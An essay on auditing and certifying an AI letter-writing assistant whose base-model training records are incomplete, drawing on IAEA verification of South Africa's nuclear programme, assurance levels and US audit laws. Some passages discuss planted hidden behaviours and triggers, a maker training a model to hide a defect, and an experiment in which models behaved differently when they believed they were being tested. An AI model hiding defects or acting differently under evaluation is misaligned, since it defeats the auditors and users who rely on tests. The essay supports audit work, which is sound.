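Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a longer unverified history than any of these fields. South Africa produced enriched uranium for years outside international inspection, built six nuclear devices and then dismantled them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material and facilities that October. The list didn't mention the weapons programme, which the president disclosed only in March 1993. VERTIC (2021), a treaty-verification organisation, calls the South African case the only practical experience of trying to verify how much weapons-usable material such a programme had produced.

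In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from a US government laboratory, former nuclear inspectors explain that a country's declaration is correct if the country has everything it lists, and complete if it has left nothing out. Inspectors could establish correctness by measuring the material, but to judge completeness they had to work out how much the country's plants had ever produced.

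One method was to balance the uranium-235, the form of uranium that fuels reactors and weapons. An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product rich in uranium-235 and a much larger amount of depleted waste. All the uranium-235 that went in must be somewhere:

feed × its share of uranium-235 = product × its share + waste × its share + losses

Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, or 711 kg. It declares 300 kg of product enriched to 90%, which contains 270 kg of uranium-235. The remaining 99.7 tonnes of waste at 0.44% contain about 439 kg, so only about 2 kg of uranium-235 is missing. But an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured share in the waste would change the result by 10 kg, so the balance can be no more accurate than the measurements of the waste, the least valuable material.

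The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies in the material balances of the country's two enrichment plants. The managers of the pilot plant, which made the weapons material, valued depleted uranium so little that they never set up a formal programme to control its measurement. One inspector recalls in PNNL's interviews that this made a proper balance impossible.

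The team therefore also estimated how much the pilot plant could have produced, using records of electricity consumption, which parts of the plant were running, and material going in and out. It made random checks for consistency and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. According to PNNL, the inspectors rebuilt 15 years of operation with hand calculators, and forensic laboratories in several countries tested samples of the records and confirmed their dates. The reconstruction was possible only because South Africa happened to have kept many records from the mid-1970s, although the rules required it to keep them for only five years.

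The IAEA's wording changed as the evidence improved. In 1992 the team "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. After four more visits and a review of many thousands of records, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the pilot plant could have made. This resembles an accountant's move from limited to reasonable assurance, though the IAEA didn't use those terms.

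The 1992 report also shows how little a negative finding can rule out. The team had visited a military site in the Kalahari and found no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. That was true as far as anyone knows, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site for a test. The published report gave no indication of a weapons programme, although one inspector recalled in the PNNL interviews that the amount of highly enriched uranium was too large to be just reactor fuel. A reader could have wrongly concluded from the report that South Africa had never had a weapons programme.

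Other gaps never closed completely. South Africa withheld shipping documents to protect its suppliers. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, and officials had destroyed most of the secret documents by the day before the president's announcement. For that uranium, the IAEA concluded only that nothing suggested substantial amounts were missing. It left the discrepancy at the second plant, which made reactor fuel, for later work. The IAEA's annual statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

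A model's maker could offer similar evidence about computation. If it declares that it trained the base model on 6 trillion tokens, the examiner could estimate the processor hours required and compare them with the data centre's logs and electricity bills. A maker that used 30% more hours than expected would have to explain the difference, perhaps with a failed run or an undeclared training stage.

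This check could expose a large undeclared stage but not a particular set of texts. Uranium-235 that goes into a plant has to come out somewhere, whereas a model's weights don't keep a measurable quantity of each text. A million patient letters would add too little computation to show up in the estimate, and using them in place of other text of the same length would add none. The inspectors could also tolerate small errors because a weapon takes many kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but a single patient's file in the training data would make the claim about medical records false.

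## What a partial certificate can establish

The examiner has tested the letter-writing assistant, replayed its fine-tuning, compared its weights with those of other models and asked the base model's maker for its files. The examiner still can't account for the base model's training data and must decide which claims to sign, how much confidence to attach to each, and what to write about the rest.

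### Four levels of assurance

Accountants mostly distinguish two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For audits of the most capable AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor gets more access, spends more time and relies less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor should be able to exclude | What the auditor can't exclude |
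|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a little internal information; the company's statements about training | Glaring faults that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs and data; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; a selection of only the favourable test results | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
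| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all machines; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new ways of evading the checks |

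Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors had piloted AAL-1, but AAL-4 was infeasible.

They also say that an audit report must state the scope, including any exclusions and the reasons for them; the assurance level; the conclusions, with any reservations; the reasoning behind each conclusion; and recommendations. The company's board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary of the scope, level and conclusions. Their examples of reasons for an exclusion are a lack of resources, inapplicability and denied access. An auditor of an older model would often need to add that the evidence no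 longer exists.

### Where a model without early records fits

The AAL descriptions assume that training records exist, so it isn't obvious where a model without them belongs. An auditor could easily examine such a model at AAL-1, where the company only has to attest to how it trained the model, but then nobody would check the training history.

AAL-2 is harder to reach. The auditor works from samples of the training logs and data and assumes that they represent the rest. If the early records are gone, every sample comes from the later stages, and the auditor can learn almost nothing about a pretraining mix from fine-tuning data. Interviewing the people who trained the model could partly make up for this. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and thinks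 auditors need access to people more than to documents. An engineer's memory of which archives the team downloaded is weak evidence that the team used nothing else, but it could help the auditor decide where to look.

Claims about unrecorded training can't reach AAL-3 or AAL-4, because those levels depend on logs that the developer protected against tampering when it made them. Claims about later training still can, so it makes more sense to assign a level to each claim than to the model as a whole. For the assistant, the examiner has repeated every step of the fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence about that stage than AAL-2 requires. For pretraining, the examiner has only the maker's short report, and the maker hasn't given the examiner a formal statement.

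Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For training data, this is fair only if the company has a list of the data, so the auditor should ask whether one exists and report any refusal to answer.

### When a partial certificate is informative

A partial certificate covers some claims or some stages of training and names what it leaves out. It gives its reader useful information under five conditions:

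1. Each claim is specific enough for evidence to contradict it.
2. The examiner names what is missing and why.
3. The missing history could not overturn the claim, or could change it only within known limits.
4. A model with the defect in question would probably have failed the test.
5. The certificate lapses when the model or its use changes.

The examiner can make a claim specific by using a method devised for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls a claim auditable if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the exact policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and names the missing record if it is undecidable.

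Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The exact claim is that every external email with an attachment in March had prior approval on the firm's authorization server. The mail system's log shows one such email with no approval on the server. That email contradicts the claim, provided the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved it. For another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the server's log when it moved its storage, so nobody can tell whether that email had approval.

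Claims about training data work the same way. Finding one clinic letter in the data contradicts the claim that it contains no clinic letters, but only a complete record of the data can support that claim.

To find out whether a gap in the records matters to a claim, the examiner can assume the worst about what is missing and check whether the claim would still be true. If the base model's maker had trained on a million stolen patient files, it would still be true that the assistant installed at a practice is the file the examiner tested, and that the company's 4,000 sample letters contain no patients' details. But the claim that no medical records were used at any stage of training would be false.

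A partial certificate can partly support claims about behaviour. The error rate on newly written letters is valid regardless of what the base model learned, but only for requests like those in the test. A control outside the model, such as the separate program that checks doses, can limit the damage from other requests.

A certificate also has to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the auditor downgrade it when one of them changes materially. They concede that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. New instructions, a new source of documents or a looser filter can change how a model behaves even if its weights stay the same.

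Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that consider the system around a model. They cite a count in which 57.3% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, so examiners have few examples to follow. If the company connected the assistant to a new patient database that lists doses in different units, the earlier test results could no longer hold, even though the weights had not changed.

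### What a pass is worth

Passing a test is good evidence only if a bad model would probably have failed it. Suppose the examiner is looking for a particular defect, such as a habit of steering patients towards one brand of medicine. Assume that 10% of comparable models have it and that 95% of sound models pass the test. If d is the share of defective models that pass, then

Pr( defect | pass ) = 0.10d / ( 0.10d + 0.90 × 0.95 )

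The numerator is the share of all models that are defective and pass anyway. The denominator is the share of all models that pass.

| Defective models that pass | Chance of a defect after a pass | Chance of a defect after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 42% | 4.7% | 56% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

With the best tool in AuditBench, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. If defective models pass a certification test at about that rate, a pass halves the chance of a defect, from 10% to about 5%. If they pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.5%, though the certificate would look the same. To bring the chance down to 1%, the test would have to catch about 91% of defective models.

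The 10% starting estimate is the most doubtful of these numbers because nobody has counted how many models have such defects. A practice that distrusts the maker and starts at 50% would still put the chance of a defect at about 31% after the model passed the test that misses 42%. The examiner should therefore publish the two pass rates so that readers can apply them to their own starting estimates.

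The examiner can estimate the pass rates by fine-tuning copies of the base model to have the defect, mixing them with sound copies, and giving them all to a colleague to test without knowing which is which. If 21 of 50 defective copies pass, the estimate is 42%, but with so few copies the true share could be between about 28% and 56%. The chance that a model has the defect despite passing would then be between 3.2% and 6.1%. Natural defects may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

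The estimate can be too optimistic if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit lab, in which models answered the same tasks more cautiously when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an examiner can't rely on that reasoning to detect the problem. The simplest precaution when testing the assistant is to send the trial requests in exactly the form that practices use, without any sign of an audit.

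Adding a second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the second test were independent and had the same pass rates of 42% and 95%, passing both would lower the chance of a defect to about 2%. The two tests are unlikely to be independent, though, because a maker that trained its model to hide a defect in conversation has probably made the defect harder to find by other means too.

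### A certificate for the letter-writing assistant

Suppose the examiner has finished the work and asked the maker twice for its list of training data, without getting a reply. The certificate might begin like this:

> This certificate covers version 1.0 of the assistant, which the file fingerprint in the annex identifies. It does not cover the training of the base model. On 3 March and 14 April, the examiner asked the base model's maker for a list of the model's training data and received none. The examiner therefore draws no conclusion about whether the base model was trained on medical records.

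The claims follow, with a finding for each:

| Claim | Finding | Basis, or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The practices have the same file that the examiner tested | Supported | Matching fingerprints |
| The company made the assistant by fine-tuning the named base model on 4,000 listed letters and nothing else | Supported | Exact replay of all 1,500 training steps |
| The 4,000 letters contain no real patient's details | Supported, limited assurance | The examiner read every letter; staff stated that they had invented the cases |
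| At most 6.5% of drafts contain an error | Supported for requests like those in the test | 120 errors in 3,000 newly written letters (4%); 95% confidence |
| At most 0.1% of drafts disclose another patient's details | Supported for requests like those in the test | None in 3,000 letters; 95% confidence |
| The separate checking program misses at most 1% of wrong doses | Supported for the kinds of error tested | It blocked all 300 drafts with deliberate errors; 95% confidence |
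| The assistant never drafts a wrong dose | Refused | 11 of the 3,000 drafts contained one |
| The assistant is safe | Refused | The claim names no standard and no conditions |
| No medical records went into the model at any stage | Undecidable | The maker's data list, and a way to connect it to the weights |
| The maker trained the base model from scratch | Undecidable | Early checkpoints and logs; the weights show no sign of descent from 40 listed models |
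| The assistant has no hidden trigger | Undecidable | No known record or test would settle it; a scan proposed no trigger that worked |

The examiner refuses a claim if the evidence contradicts it or if no possible evidence could contradict it. In both cases the company can submit a narrower claim, as it did when it replaced its claim about doses with one about the checking program. An undecidable claim stays open until someone produces the missing evidence, and nobody can currently do that for the hidden trigger.

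The conditions of use limit what the gap can do to patients:

- The practice uses version 1.0 with the listed settings and keeps the dose-checking program switched on.
- A clinician reads and signs every letter.
- Staff use the assistant only for letters to patients about appointments, test results and referrals.
- Staff do not paste text from outside the practice into a request, since that text could contain a trigger.

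The certificate lasts 12 months. It lapses sooner if the company changes the weights, the instructions or the checking program, if it connects the assistant to another records system, or if anyone reports a serious fault in the base model. The ban on pasted text is inconvenient because many letters answer something a patient wrote. A practice that can't work without pasting would have to use the assistant outside the certificate or ask the company for a version that the examiner has tested with pasted messages.

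This certificate gives a fairly clear answer to a practice that mainly worries about wrong doses. It doesn't establish whether the product was trained on medical records, so a practice that has promised its patients never to use such a product should probably buy something else. It would also be little help to a patient who wants to know why the assistant wrote a particular sentence. Cen and colleagues argue more generally that access to a finished model may not satisfy someone who contests a decision and wants to trace the developer's choices.

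### Overlooked exclusions, lost records and cost

The most obvious objection to the certificate is that few people will read the table. A practice manager sees "independently certified" on the company's website and assumes the certificate covers everything. Brundage and colleagues describe the same danger in audits of large developers, where a true, favourable finding about one product misleads anyone who takes it as a verdict on the whole company.

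The examiner can reduce this danger by stating the gap in the certificate's opening paragraph and allowing the company to advertise the certificate only by reproducing that paragraph in full. The examiner can also show the draft to 20 practice managers and ask them whether it rules out medical records in the base model. If most still say yes after a rewrite, the examiner should give the company a private report instead. Some buyers will still see only a badge, which is a good reason to be strict about wording. But withholding the error rates from buyers who do read the certificate would not make the others safer.

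The objection that accepting gaps rewards poor record-keeping is harder to answer. Under the scheme above, a maker whose list shows medical records gets a refusal, while a maker that has deleted its list gets "undecidable", which looks better. A maker that expects a refusal therefore has a reason to delete its list.

Deleting incriminating records is more likely to help a maker when missing records are common. Suppose 100 makers claim they used no medical records, but 20 of them did. Of those 20, 16 never kept a list of their data, and the other four delete theirs. Another 64 makers also never kept a list. If the examiner can verify the remaining lists, the claim is supported for 16 makers and undecidable for 84. Of those 84, 20 used medical records. That is 24%, hardly more than the 20% among all makers, so buyers have little reason to hold a missing list against a maker.

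Now suppose record-keeping spreads until only ten makers never kept a list, two of which used medical records. The other 18 makers that used medical records delete their lists. The claim is supported for 72 makers and undecidable for 28, and 20 of the 28 (71%) used medical records. By then a buyer should treat a missing list as a warning. Examiners can accept gaps in records today without rewarding deletion much, but only if they become less willing to accept them as record-keeping becomes normal.

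An examiner could avoid the problem by refusing to certify any model without a complete record, but this would favour firms that can afford to retrain. Training a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 with ordinary software takes a little over a million processor hours. Keeping a record like Liu and Sharma's would bring the cost of the run to roughly $3 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour. For the partial certificate, a clinician's 500 hours of checking 3,000 letters would still cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. The company might be able to afford that, but probably not a new base model.

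Small companies could still build on a documented model that someone else has paid for. Strictly refusing to certify models with unknown histories would push them to do this, which seems right for some products. If a fault could kill someone before anybody notices it, the cost to smaller competitors is a weak argument for accepting an unknown history. For letters that a clinician reads first, refusal would mostly deprive practices of information about products they will buy anyway.

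### Cut-off dates

A cut-off date would let examiners tighten the rule without punishing makers for failing to keep records that nobody had asked for. For models trained up to that date, examiners would accept a named gap. For models trained later, they would refuse a certificate if a record were missing. The EU's rules on training summaries already work a little like this, since their clause on justified gaps covers only models from before August 2025.

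The exemption should cover only files whose fingerprints were public before the cut-off, so that makers can't pass off a new model as an old one. Release dates on a website are easy to change, but a fingerprint published before the cut-off shows that the weights already existed.

Derived models are harder to classify. If the company fine-tunes its old base model again in 2029, counting the result as new would exclude every product built on an older model, while counting it as old would let the gap in its records persist for as long as anyone keeps building on those weights. A workable compromise is to require full records of all work done after the old base model, and to end the base model's exemption at a later date, perhaps three years on, when documented alternatives should be easier to find.

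The rule would also have to cover distillation, because a maker could train a new model in 2029 entirely on text generated by an undocumented older model. The older model should count as part of the new model's history, including the gap in the older model's own records.

This works only if examiners use the same date. Otherwise a maker with poor records will go to the most lenient examiner, the kind of opinion shopping that Brundage and colleagues fear if audit standards are too flexible. Legislators or a body that accredits auditors would probably have to set the date.

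### US laws and the White House accord

Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the Illinois and California bills. None of these laws seems to set a cut-off date or any other rule for missing training records.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers of the most capable models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The audit report describes any failure to comply, assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements. According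 to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. This last requirement may be hard to apply, since Krywko found that nobody has agreed on what a rigorous AI audit involves.

The developer may black out parts of the report to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it blacked out and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

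The Illinois auditor is entitled to all necessary materials, but that right doesn't help if the materials don't exist. DLA Piper mentions a duty to keep audit reports but no duty to keep training records. A developer could therefore probably pass the audit without knowing what was in an older model's pretraining data, unless it had committed to knowing this in its own framework.

Missing records could affect whether the law applies. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on later training would be over the limit, but would appear to be under it if it had recorded only the original run. The company with the letter-writing assistant is far too small for any of this to apply,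 and its base model's maker probably is too.

California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The agency can consider inadequate documentation when deciding whether to suspend an auditor, but this means the auditor's own files, not the developer's.

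A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only people on a state register may offer or carry out the audits it covers, and they must give the client a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, the examiner of the letter-writing assistant might not have to register, because most of the certificate's claims concern the product rather than legal compliance.

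Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing for auditors. DLA Piper cites the law as SB 384, while the Transparency Coalition cites it as HB 797. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft that would have the federal government license auditors and would require the largest developers to hire them.

The independent assessments under the White House accord, to which OpenAI linked Apollo's work, are also voluntary. They cover a company's safety controls, which an assessor can examine without records of how the company trained its older models.
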